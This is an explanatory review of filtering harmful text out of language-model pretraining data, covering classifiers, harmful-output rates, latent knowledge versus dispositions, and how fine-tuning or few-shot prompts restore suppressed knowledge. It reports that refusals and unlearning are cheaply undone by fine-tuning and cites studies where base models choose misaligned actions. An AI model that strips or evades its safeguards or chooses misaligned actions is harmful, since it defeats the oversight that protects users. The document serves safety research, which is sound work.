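# Safety filtering of pretraining data: lower harmful output versus changed knowledge and dispositions

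## Base models, safety filtering and the question it leaves open

Safety filtering removes text that a developer judges dangerous or harmful from a language model's training data, such as papers on making a virus more transmissible, abusive forum posts, or essays about AI systems that deceive the people who run them. Models trained on the filtered data often produce less harmful output than models trained on everything, and filtering has become one of the main proposals for making AI systems safer to release openly. It is less clear whether filtering prevents a model from acquiring some knowledge or tendency, or whether the model still acquires it but shows it less often until somebody brings it out.

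### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, starts with random weights. A program runs passages of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody marks which passages are true, kind or safe to repeat. The model can learn anything that helps it predict the next token, including grammar, organic chemistry and the way people insult each other in comment threads.

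*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining in unusual detail. The team's largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. This stage took most of the computing and gave the model most of its knowledge. The team also produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, so a developer who wants to keep a subject out now has to check synthetic text as well as web pages.

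Late in pretraining, developers usually switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, typically while lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this phase annealing and note that others call it midtraining. Their own models were trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data and then 50 billion tokens of annealing data. For the model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), developers dropped the lower-quality web text entirely at this point and added far more code, mathematics and worked examples of instructions and answers. If a filter covers only the first, larger dataset, a subject removed from the web data may return in the annealing data, where each document makes up a larger share of the total.

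A base model is a language model after pretraining, including annealing, and before any training to follow instructions or refuse requests. This boundary has blurred in practice, because the German-English model's annealing data contained instruction examples, some of them about safety, and K2-Horizon's contained transcripts of models using tools. A base model still basically continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

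Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. It also includes fine-tuning on demonstrations. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset, and anyone with the weights and some computing power can do it. Refusal training is also part of post-training. The developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with polite refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until refusal becomes the likely response.

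### How a safety filter works

The crudest filters are old and nearly universal. They drop pages from particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity, and they remove only a small amount of harmful text, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Filtering for a specific danger takes more work. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They followed the general procedure for this kind of filtering. A classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and the developer picks a threshold and removes every document above it. The model then trains from scratch on what remains.

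Developers can produce the score in many ways. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues tried, the one that takes the least compute counts how densely a document mentions names from a list of hazardous substances and similar terms. Another, which takes slightly more, learns which words and word pairs are typical of harmful text. They also fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples, and gave a large one a written description of what to flag. A further method uses a "canary", a model that has trained on or been shown harmful documents. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful ones. The large model took too much compute to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so the team settled on the small fine-tuned one. Developers can also chain methods, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they used a keyword list to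 pick out the documents that a classifier would then examine.

Every such filter keeps some harmful text (false negatives) and removes some harmless text (false positives). Engineers measure the first error with recall, the share of all harmful text that the filter catches, and the second with precision, the share of removed text that really was harmful. Lowering the threshold for removal generally raises recall and lowers precision. For a developer worried about weapons, missed documents look like the worse error, because a capable model might learn a fact from a handful of them, and O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Filtering this way also tends to remove harmless text on neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary chemistry when the target is chemical weapons.

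*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a safety classifier by regrading 975 documents from its most severe class. The second grading confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% harmless. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, search-engine spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. The project used the classifier's scores to select documents for annotation, not to delete them. Deleting the whole class would have removed mostly harmless pages, and would not have shown how much harmful text remained undetected in the lower classes.

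Testing a classifier in advance is also hard. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write some. The large prompted model did best on those, with an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 0.96 against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. But adding the prompted model as a second check on real training data made the filter worse. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. O'Brien and colleagues point out that harmfulness also depends on context and varies between languages and cultures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs and damage to the quality of the dataset as further problems with filtering.

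All of this assumes that filters remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue for filtering individual tokens instead. A harmless article may contain two dangerous sentences, and a document-level filter must either keep both sentences or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English pages, which suggests that short passages can teach a model a good deal.

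Token-level filtering labels each token and acts only on the flagged ones. Rathi and Radford try two versions of it. With loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the passage as context, but the model is not trained to predict them. This keeps the passage coherent but may still let the model form some internal representation of the flagged material. Removal prevents this by replacing the flagged tokens with a neutral placeholder, so the model never processes them. The resulting text has many gaps.

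Outsiders mostly cannot tell which of these methods a commercial developer uses. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mention filtering pretraining data for harm, but that none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more detailed than some. The model's developers filtered out sexual content and personal data, added separate safety post-training, and left detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

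### Why filtering looked better than refusal training

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining in the weights. O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, objects that the unsafe knowledge is still there and that a bad actor with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads that work, calls removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost".

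Other methods, such as unlearning, try to remove knowledge a model has already acquired rather than train it to refuse. Fine-tuning often undoes unlearning too, and Rathi and Radford conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

Filtering pretraining data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that trained the models, argues that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is of little help to a bomber even if it never refuses a question. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Stephen Casper, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, went further in a University of Oxford press release (2025). He said that because the unwanted knowledge was removed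 from the start, the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts.

A model cannot store a document that was never in its training data, but it can still learn much of what the document contained. The filter may miss a second copy, other documents may mention the same facts in passing, or the model may work out the answer from related subjects. Filtering is even less able to rule out a tendency such as rudeness or deceit, because no particular document contains it. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) dispute the claim that leaving out dangerous data prevents dangerous capabilities. They argue that in the biological models they studied, dangerous knowledge either returned with little effort or had never really been removed.

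### Two readings of a lower score

Suppose a developer pretrains two base models with the same design, settings and amount of text. One trains on the full corpus, and the other on a version in which a filter has removed the harmful documents and ordinary ones have replaced them. Chen and colleagues built pairs of this kind, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of examples. The developer then gives both models the same thousand prompts, and a grader marks 300 of the first model's responses as harmful and 100 of the second's (these figures are invented). The filter clearly had an effect, but these counts don't show what it changed in the model.

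One possible explanation is that the filtered model lacks the knowledge needed to produce the harmful output. Suppose a step in a laboratory procedure appeared in forty documents and the filter removed all of them. If the model cannot work out the step from anything else, the step is not in its weights and no prompt will bring it out. Anyone who wants the model to have that information must find it elsewhere and add it.

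The other reading is that the filtered model can still produce abuse but does so less often. Pretraining fits the model's probabilities to its data, so if abusive replies make up a smaller share of the data, an abusive continuation becomes less probable. But the model may still have learned everything it needs to write abuse from novels, court reports and news stories about harassment. In that case, the grader sees fewer insults because the model produces them less often by default, and a few examples in the prompt or a short fine-tuning run might be enough to make them more probable again.

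Both readings fit the count of 100, and both could be true of the same model, with some facts gone and some habits only less frequent. Restoring the behaviour by training doesn't settle the question either. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict protein sequences. They could restore the lost performance by training on the removed sequences, for about 80 dollars of computing even in the largest model. That training may uncover knowledge the model still had or teach it again, but the low cost matters for misuse in either case.

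The answer matters most to people who release weights. They cannot recall a model once others have copied it, and, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes, users can trivially disable any content filter placed around it. An attacker needs suitable data and some skill to supply knowledge the model lacks, but may need neither if the model has the knowledge and only expresses it less.

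Post-training changes the base model's weights again, so a tendency that filtering only made rarer could return during ordinary training unrelated to it. If filtering instead removed knowledge, the model might be unable to recognise and refuse questions about a dangerous subject, a concern that Rathi and Radford take seriously. Scores on the base model may not help much in telling these cases apart. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that such scores did not reliably track results after post-training. The paper mainly studied software engineering, but it would be rash to assume that base-model scores are a better guide to harmfulness.

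Some developers already use test scores to choose training data. The K2 Team picked its data mix by predicted benchmark results, and Chen and colleagues tuned their filter's threshold by weighing a test of hazardous knowledge against tests of useful skills. A developer could likewise choose between filters by measuring harmful output. If that measure reflects only how readily a model expresses what it has learned, the developer will pick the filter that most reduces this expression on the test prompts, without knowing whether it also changed the model's knowledge or dispositions.

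## Harmful-output rates, latent knowledge and dispositions

A developer who picks a filter by its test score is usually relying on the harmful-output rate, the share of a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts that a grader marks as harmful. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can lead to a harmful response on one run and a harmless one on the next. Each prompt x therefore has some probability of producing a harmful output, and the harmful-output rate, H, is the average of those probabilities:

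H = E[P(harmful output given x)], with x drawn from D

D is the benchmark's distribution of prompts, and E is the average over D. If a developer runs each of 1,000 prompts once and the grader marks 80 responses as harmful, the estimate of H is 8%.

### How much the score depends on the test

The same model can have very different values of H on different sets of prompts. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators of the same design on datasets in which between 0% and 9.6% of the pictures were flagged as unsafe. They defined the rate of unsafe output as above, as a probability over a distribution of prompts. A tenth of their test prompts were ordinary requests, and the rest were meant to elicit violence, nudity and other unsafe content. On the whole test, the model trained without flagged pictures produced unsafe output for 16.6% of prompts, and the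 model trained on the largest share of flagged pictures did so for 26.4%. On the ordinary prompts alone, every model's rate was between 0.5% and 1.5%. If nine-tenths of the prompts had been ordinary, the same two models would have had rates of about 2.9% and 3.4%, and the flagged training pictures would have seemed to make little difference.

The harmful-output rate H also depends on the grader. Friedrich and colleagues had four classifiers judge the same outputs, and the rates for the model trained without flagged pictures ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. The classifiers agreed that this model was the safest of those trained on the full collection, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than any single rate.

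With text, the grader must also decide whether to count attempts or successes. If a model responds to a request for a dangerous chemical procedure with one that would never work, a grader looking for compliance marks the response as harmful, while a grader checking the chemistry marks it as harmless. A filter that removed only the chemistry from the training data would lower the rate under the second grader and might leave it unchanged under the first. Both graders count an insult and a usable weapon recipe as one harmful output each, so two models with the same H can differ a great deal in how dangerous they are.

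### What happens outside the benchmark

In an invented example, an unfiltered base model has a harmful-output rate of 8% on neutral prompts, and an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data has a rate of 2%. When a few examples of harmful questions with harmful answers precede each prompt, both rates rise to about 60%. A simple calculation shows how such a pattern could arise.

In a hypothetical example, a base model assigns some probability to each prompt being the start of an abusive document rather than an ordinary one. It continues abusive documents harmfully 60% of the time and ordinary ones never. If the unfiltered model's harmful-output rate on neutral prompts is 8%, it assigns a probability of about 13% to the document being abusive. If the filtered model's rate is 2%, it assigns about 3%. If each harmful example in the prompt multiplies the odds of an abusive document by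 20, one example raises the harmful-output rate to 45% for the unfiltered model and 24% for the filtered one. After two examples the rates are 59% and 56%, and after three both are about 60%. In this example, filtering lowered the initial probability the model assigns to an abusive document but did not change its ability to write one.

Real networks may not work this way, and the result would be different if the filter had removed something the model needed to answer correctly. The examples might then make the filtered model just as willing to answer, but its answers would be wrong. Still, a fourfold difference on neutral prompts can coexist with no difference on the prompts that someone seeking harmful output would choose. An average over D cannot show this if D contains no prompts with examples.

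H also leaves out the effect of further training, because it describes one set of weights. In one test in *DataShield* (2026), a version of the open-weight model Llama 3 complied with 12.75% of a set of harmful requests. It complied with 60% after fine-tuning on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, even though a filter had first removed the fifth of the collection that looked most likely to weaken the model's safety. This filter worked on fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data, but the result gives some idea of how much a rate can change when nobody is trying to change it.

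Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all the image generators on a small set of attractive photographs that all four classifiers rated as entirely safe, and every model's rate of unsafe output rose. The rate for the model trained without flagged pictures went from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that the training made the models better at realistic pictures in general, and that classifiers flag realistic pictures more readily. If so, the rise comes partly from new skill and should not be taken as the return of something the filter had suppressed.

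### Dispositions

A model's disposition is its probability of harmful output, P(harmful output given x), in every situation x, including situations no benchmark contains, together with how stable those probabilities are when further training slightly changes the weights. H summarizes part of this information in one number. In the invented example, the two models have different harmful-output rates on neutral prompts but the same rate on prompts with examples, and a description of their dispositions has to include both facts.

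In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use a similar but narrower idea, which they call an alignment prior. It is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant. Aligned behaviour here roughly means behaviour that serves the people the AI works for rather than aims of its own. They estimate the prior with thousands of short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action.

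The simple conditional analysis of dispositions holds that a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives a counterexample in which a fragile glass is wrapped in packing material. It would not break if struck, yet it still seems fragile. The packing is a mask, because it stops the glass from breaking without altering the glass. A content filter that checks a chatbot's replies before the user sees them is a mask in the same sense. Some philosophers answer that the wrapped glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only when struck without its packing. This dispute matters little for a model with open weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

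David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) describes a different kind of counterexample to the simple analysis, C. B. Martin's electro-fink. This device is attached to a dead wire and makes the wire live the moment a conductor touches it, so a test finds current in a wire that was dead until the test. Lewis calls this a finkish lack of a disposition. Fine-tuning a model on abusive text to find out whether it has an abusive tendency could go wrong in the same way, since the training may create the tendency. Putting examples in the prompt avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged, although the prompt may supply information that the model lacked.

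Lewis would also object to counting stability as part of the disposition. In his view, a glass that would lose its fragility the instant somebody struck it is still fragile now, whatever would happen to it later. That seems right about the word "fragile", but developers almost always train a base model further before anyone uses it, and a low rate of harmful output that lasts only until then is of little practical use to them.

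### Four states behind the same low score

A filtered model with a 2% harmful-output rate may lack some piece of knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not express it. In either case, it may lack a harmful tendency or have one that it rarely shows.

Knowledge is absent when the model's weights do not contain the information and the model cannot infer it from what they do contain. The model then fails on neutral questions, rephrased questions and questions that follow worked examples, unless the prompt contains the answer.

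Latent knowledge is information that a model's weights contain but ordinary prompts do not bring out. For example, a base model may continue a hard question with more questions, but answer it correctly when the prompt includes other questions with answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested for latent knowledge by placing 16 question-and-answer pairs before each question about biology relevant to weapons. They also fine-tuned the models and directly disturbed their internal activity to bring out any knowledge that prompts could not.

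A tendency is absent when the probability of harmful output stays low across the whole profile, even after small updates to the weights. This standard is demanding, but a model can meet it and still be capable of harmful output. For example, a model could have read every insult in English and still almost never produce one in a conversation, whatever was said earlier.

A tendency is present but rarely triggered when the probability is low on the benchmark's prompts and high on some others. This is true of both models in the invented example. The trigger could be an attack, but it could also be an angry user, a role-playing game or a request in another language, if the benchmark contains none of these.

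Showing that a model has some knowledge or tendency is much easier than showing that it lacks it. One prompt that reliably draws out a correct answer, without giving it away, is enough to show that the model has the knowledge, but even a thousand failed prompts don't rule out that another would succeed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial tests like theirs can give only a lower bound on the worst a model might do. Claims that a filtered model lacks a capability or tendency therefore depend on how thoroughly researchers tested for it.

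### Hard cases

Some filtered models do not fit neatly into these states. Suppose a filter removes every document that gives the year a certain reservoir closed, but keeps two harmless documents, one that puts the closure a year after the dam's inspection and another that dates the inspection to 1986. A model trained on this data may well get the year wrong if it must answer at once, but it could recall both facts and work out 1987 if it writes out its reasoning first.

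If a model can work out an answer it hasn't stored, it would be misleading to call the knowledge absent. It is more accurate to describe how much reasoning the model needs to reach the answer. Post-training that teaches the model to reason at length could raise its rate of correct answers about a filtered subject without adding any facts about that subject. A harmful-output rate measured on short, immediate answers would not predict this increase.

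Friedrich and colleagues found something close to this in their image experiments. After they removed every training picture that any of the four classifiers flagged as unsafe, 13.6% of their test prompts still produced unsafe images. Missed pictures are an unlikely explanation, because even in the more loosely filtered collection used for the other models, a majority of the remaining three classifiers flagged only 1% of the pictures. Training on real photographs instead of synthetic ones raised the rate to 23.1%. Replacing the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator, with one built for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%, so the encoder accounted for part of the remainder. They attribute much of the rest to the generator's ability to combine individually safe elements into an unsafe picture. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations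 and did not observe the combining directly, but it fits how image generators routinely handle harmless requests for things that no training picture shows.

A model can also lack a fact but readily use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Their filtered models did well with the abstract, and someone who saw only those answers might think the models knew the biology. Philosophers call this mimicking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polystyrene dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates polystyrene hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, but only because of the man, not because it is fragile. Similarly, an abstract in the prompt can make a model answer as if the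 knowledge were in its weights.

These models largely lack the knowledge, but filtering has not stopped them from using it when a passage supplies it. They were base models and would pick the answer that matches a passage on any subject, so this result does not show a tendency to help with weapons. But a product built on such a model might include a search tool, which could supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person could use the search tool without the model, so the model may add little danger. That seems right for information a layperson can read and apply, but less so when the search results are hard to understand.

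The opposite mistake is to credit a model with good behaviour when it merely fails to recognise a topic. A filter might be so thorough that the model has never seen the name of a certain poison. If a request names the poison, the model gives a vague or irrelevant continuation, which the grader marks as harmless. But if the prompt describes the poison in everyday terms or explains what it is, the model might help as readily as it would with a harmless question. The benchmark result would then suggest that the model lacks a harmful tendency, even though the model never understood the request well enough to show one. Tice and colleagues raise a related concern about a model they trained on data with nearly all discussion of AI removed. It chose misaligned actions less often than an unfiltered model, but they thought it was probably unaware of the considerations that make certain actions harmful.

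Researchers can partly test whether a model recognizes harmful content. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity as it processes safe and harmful passages. If a probe can tell the passages apart, the model's internal representations carry the distinction in some form. The probes did best on models whose pretraining included, from the start, harmful material that had been rewritten with warnings or marked as harmful. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the distinction when it writes, but a failed one would be a reason to doubt that a low harmful-output rate reflects any kind of restraint.

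### Choosing filters by their scores

These distinctions matter more when a developer trains a small base model on each of many filtered datasets and keeps the filter that gives the lowest harmful-output rate, H. This selects for anything that lowers H, including changes that have little to do with knowledge or disposition. A filter might remove most web forums and leave a model that continues a rude question with a dry encyclopaedia entry. It might also make responses shorter, or make the model more likely to answer a question with another question. The grader would mark many of these responses harmless, but a few examples or some post-training could undo the change.

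The invented figures below compare four filters with an unfiltered model whose harmful-output rate is 8%. Each reduction in that rate is split into a lasting part, which would survive post-training, and a surface part, which would disappear.

| Filter | Lasting fall (points) | Surface fall (points) | Base-model rate | Rate after the surface part disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 4% | 4% |
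| Q | 2 | 1 | 5% | 6% |
| R | 3 | 2 | 3% | 5% |
| S | 1 | 5 | 2% | 7% |

The developer keeps filter S, which has the lowest base-model rate but turns out to be the worst of the four. Choosing by base-model rate need not go this badly. If the lasting and surface parts vary independently across filters, a low rate is still some evidence of a lasting fall. But if both parts are normally distributed and the surface part has twice the standard deviation of the lasting part, surface change will on average make up about four-fifths of the chosen filter's advantage over the average filter. Trying more filters increases that advantage without changing the proportion.

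Chance makes the problem slightly worse. If a developer tests 20 filters on 1,000 prompts each, and all 20 have a true rate of 4%, the lowest measured rate will typically be a little under 3%. The developer can correct this error by retesting the filter with the lowest rate on new prompts, where its rate will usually return to about 4%. To correct for surface change, the developer needs to test the model with examples in the prompt or after further training, because the model really does produce less harmful output on new prompts of the same kind.

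Developers can also choose a filter without using model outputs. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers repeatedly adjusted their filter's thresholds against 600,000 text samples that already had safety scores, trying to catch harmful text without losing informative text. This avoids selecting a filter because it makes a base model look harmless. But the filter depends on how good the safety scores are, and the developer still has to test how the resulting model behaves.

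A few recent experiments measured the same models before and after later training, which helps show whether base-model scores mislead in practice. In the image experiments, Friedrich and colleagues found that the models stayed in the same order after fine-tuning, but the gap between those trained on the least and the most unsafe material shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. A developer choosing by the base-model score would have picked the right model but overestimated its advantage after fine-tuning.

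Tice and colleagues pretrained one language model on ordinary data and a second on the same data plus synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, the first model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the second 51%. After identical post-training, the second model had the lower rate. A developer who chose between them by base-model score would therefore have discarded the model that did better after post-training. However, the initial gap was small and they trained only one model of each kind, so another run might not reproduce the reversal.

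Timing also mattered. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents to the last part of base-model training instead of spreading them throughout, the base-model rates moved further in the direction the documents pointed. The pattern was much less clear after post-training. With documents about well-behaved AI, the model that had seen them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that had seen them only at the very end. Recent training may have an outsized effect on a base model's default behaviour. If so, a developer choosing by base-model scores would tend to favour late interventions for a benefit that partly fades.

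*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compares models that trained only on safe text until rewritten harmful material and examples of refusal were introduced, at a different point for each model. The best point depended on how the researchers generated text from the models. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that received this material after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the least safe had trained on safe text throughout. With a search method that drops any continuation the model itself seems likely to label as harmful, the best base model was the one that had received the material from the start. The rankings looked similar after instruction training. The differences between the models were clearest after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, when starting at about 20% worked best with ordinary sampling.

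None of these experiments chose among dozens of filters, so they can't show how large the selection problem is for a developer who does. They do suggest that a developer who has pretrained several candidates can, as a precaution, post-train all of them before choosing one, because post-training takes little compute compared with pretraining. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours and 550 billion tokens to train each base model, while the main stage of their post-training used about 4 billion tokens.

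## What recovery by fine-tuning proves

Researchers who want to know whether a low-scoring model still holds dangerous knowledge often fine-tune it and see how quickly the score comes back. A fast return seems to show that the knowledge was in the weights all along. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model scores low on the subject.
2. A modest amount of fine-tuning restores the score.
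3. The fine-tuning data did not itself teach the model what it now gets right.
4. Therefore, the model had latent knowledge of the subject.

Test scores can show that a model started low and recovered after fine-tuning, so disputes are mostly about whether the fine-tuning data taught the answers. The argument that recovery reveals existing knowledge assumes that it did not. Without that assumption, the argument would imply that people already know whatever they can learn in an afternoon. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports recovery in image classifiers retrained without one class of picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they recognised 0% of the pictures in the missing class. One recovery method typically raised this to about 66%, even though the retraining had left that class out.

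It is hard to show that a model learned nothing new from fine-tuning, because the obvious way to restore its knowledge of biology is to train it on biology. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 5,000 virology papers and its score on a virology test rises from 30% to 65%. If the papers contain the answers to half the questions, the model could have learned those answers from the papers. To rule that out, the developer can measure how much a model that never knew the subject improves after training on the same papers, or use test questions that the papers cannot help with.

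### Recovery cost and the savings ratio

The recovery cost, C, is the amount of data or compute it takes to bring a model back to the score of an unfiltered twin. Whether a given C is low depends on how fast a model with no knowledge of the subject would learn it. The savings ratio makes this comparison:

savings ratio = C of a never-exposed control / C of the treated model

To measure recovery by fine-tuning, researchers compare two models of the same design. The treated model was pretrained on data that included the subject, then went through suppression training or unlearning. The control was pretrained on data that left the subject out. Researchers fine-tune both on the same data until they reach the same score, then divide the amount of fine-tuning the control needed by the amount the treated model needed. A ratio near 1 means that the treated model had to learn the subject afresh, as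 the control did. A high ratio means that something stored in the treated model's weights made relearning faster.

In an invented example, an ordinary model scores 70% on a biology test. Unlearning lowers its score to 30%, and a control pretrained without biology also scores 30%. The unlearned model needs 2 million tokens of biology papers to return to 70%, and the control needs 40 million to reach the same score, so the savings ratio is 40/2 = 20. After its first 2 million tokens, the control has reached only 33%, so the papers can account for roughly 3 of the 40 points that the unlearned model regained. If the unlearned model had needed 36 million tokens, the ratio would have been about 1.1, and there would be little reason to think it had kept any of its biology knowledge.

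The ratio depends on the score at which the researchers stop. If the unlearned model reaches 50% after 1 million tokens and the control after 8 million, the ratio at that score is only 8. It also depends on the test, since a model can relearn the style of biology papers long before it relearns their contents.

*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes two similar measures from earlier work. "Relearn time" is the number of passes through the removed data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy. The Anamnesis Index has a scale that is the reverse of the savings ratio's. An index near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value well below 1 suggests that information remains.

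### Capabilities under a wrapper

Some of the early evidence came from models small enough to inspect. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning rarely changes a capability much, and that the model usually learns a small adjustment on top of it, which they call a wrapper, that makes the capability look changed or gone.

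In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model to count how often a letter, mostly a, appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b always appeared exactly once more than a. The model could solve this by counting the a's and adding one, and it apparently did. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 of its neurons, it could count a's well again. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's.

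Next, they trained such models to count a's again, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning. The control, which had learned to count b but never a, took about 4,500 training steps to reach perfect accuracy. Models that had often practised counting b in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, a savings ratio between about 4.5 and 45. Models that had rarely practised b took about 3,000 steps, a ratio of about 1.5. Deleting a few neurons had shown that models of this second kind still had the ability to count a's, although a ratio so close to 1 would normally suggest fresh learning. A low savings ratio is therefore weaker evidence that an ability is gone than a high ratio is that it remains.

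Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They pretrained the models to write stories with particular features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The control had no stories with twists in its pretraining data. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists and had a classifier judge the results. This is one of six treated models beside the control:

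| Training steps | Stories with a twist, treated model | Stories with a twist, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 81% |

The treated model reached 81% by step 300 and the control by step 3,000, which suggests a savings ratio of 10, but the true ratio could be anywhere from just over 1 to nearly 100. The researchers reported only these four points, so the treated model could have reached 81% at any time after step 30, and the control at any time after step 300. Almost all the percentages for the six models are multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from a small number of stories.

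Only one other treated model started at the control's level, with twists in 12% of its stories. After 30 steps it had reached 56%, well ahead of the control, but it finished at 75%, slightly below the control. The other four still wrote twists in at least 31% of their stories before reverse fine-tuning began, so the training against twists had not worked very well on them. Loss, a smoother measure of how badly a model predicts text, is clearer evidence of stored knowledge. The treated models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

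### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that relearning time often comes without a reliable baseline. They also started from an exact definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the information is really gone, the model's weights should be no different, apart from chance variation in training, from what they would be if the true year were 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning and the answer must be zero:

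I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process and Y is the answer. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can retrain a model in a world where the organisation was founded a year later, so Deeb and Roger approximated this standard with a test.

To test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, researchers took facts that a developer wants a model to forget and split them at random into a training set and a test set. The facts had to be independent, so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the rest. For example, learning when Pac-Man came out does not help a model work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. After unlearning both sets, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the training set alone and measured its accuracy on the test set. If fine-tuning on the Pac-Man date makes the model answer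 the Juan Carlos question correctly, that answer must already have been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger mainly used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about the years of twentieth-century events, on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, and on WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. WMDP questions often shared facts, so the researchers removed every close pair, which cut the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. For MMLU, they grouped the subjects into ten broad categories and put no category in both training and testing. Each run used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing.

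The study tested three unlearning methods. One trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting other text well. Another, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful prompts and leaves it unchanged on others. The third trains the model on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, fine-tuning the unlearned models on the 628 facts brought their accuracy on the other 157 to at least 88% of the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. All three methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

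A result like this depends on the facts being independent of each other, and Deeb and Roger checked that with birth years assigned to randomly generated names. They took a model that had never seen these birth years and fine-tuned it on the training set. Its accuracy on the test set reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They also checked that the method can detect knowledge a model does have. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the answers. Accuracy on the hidden answers fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on other hidden birth years quickly brought it back to 83%.

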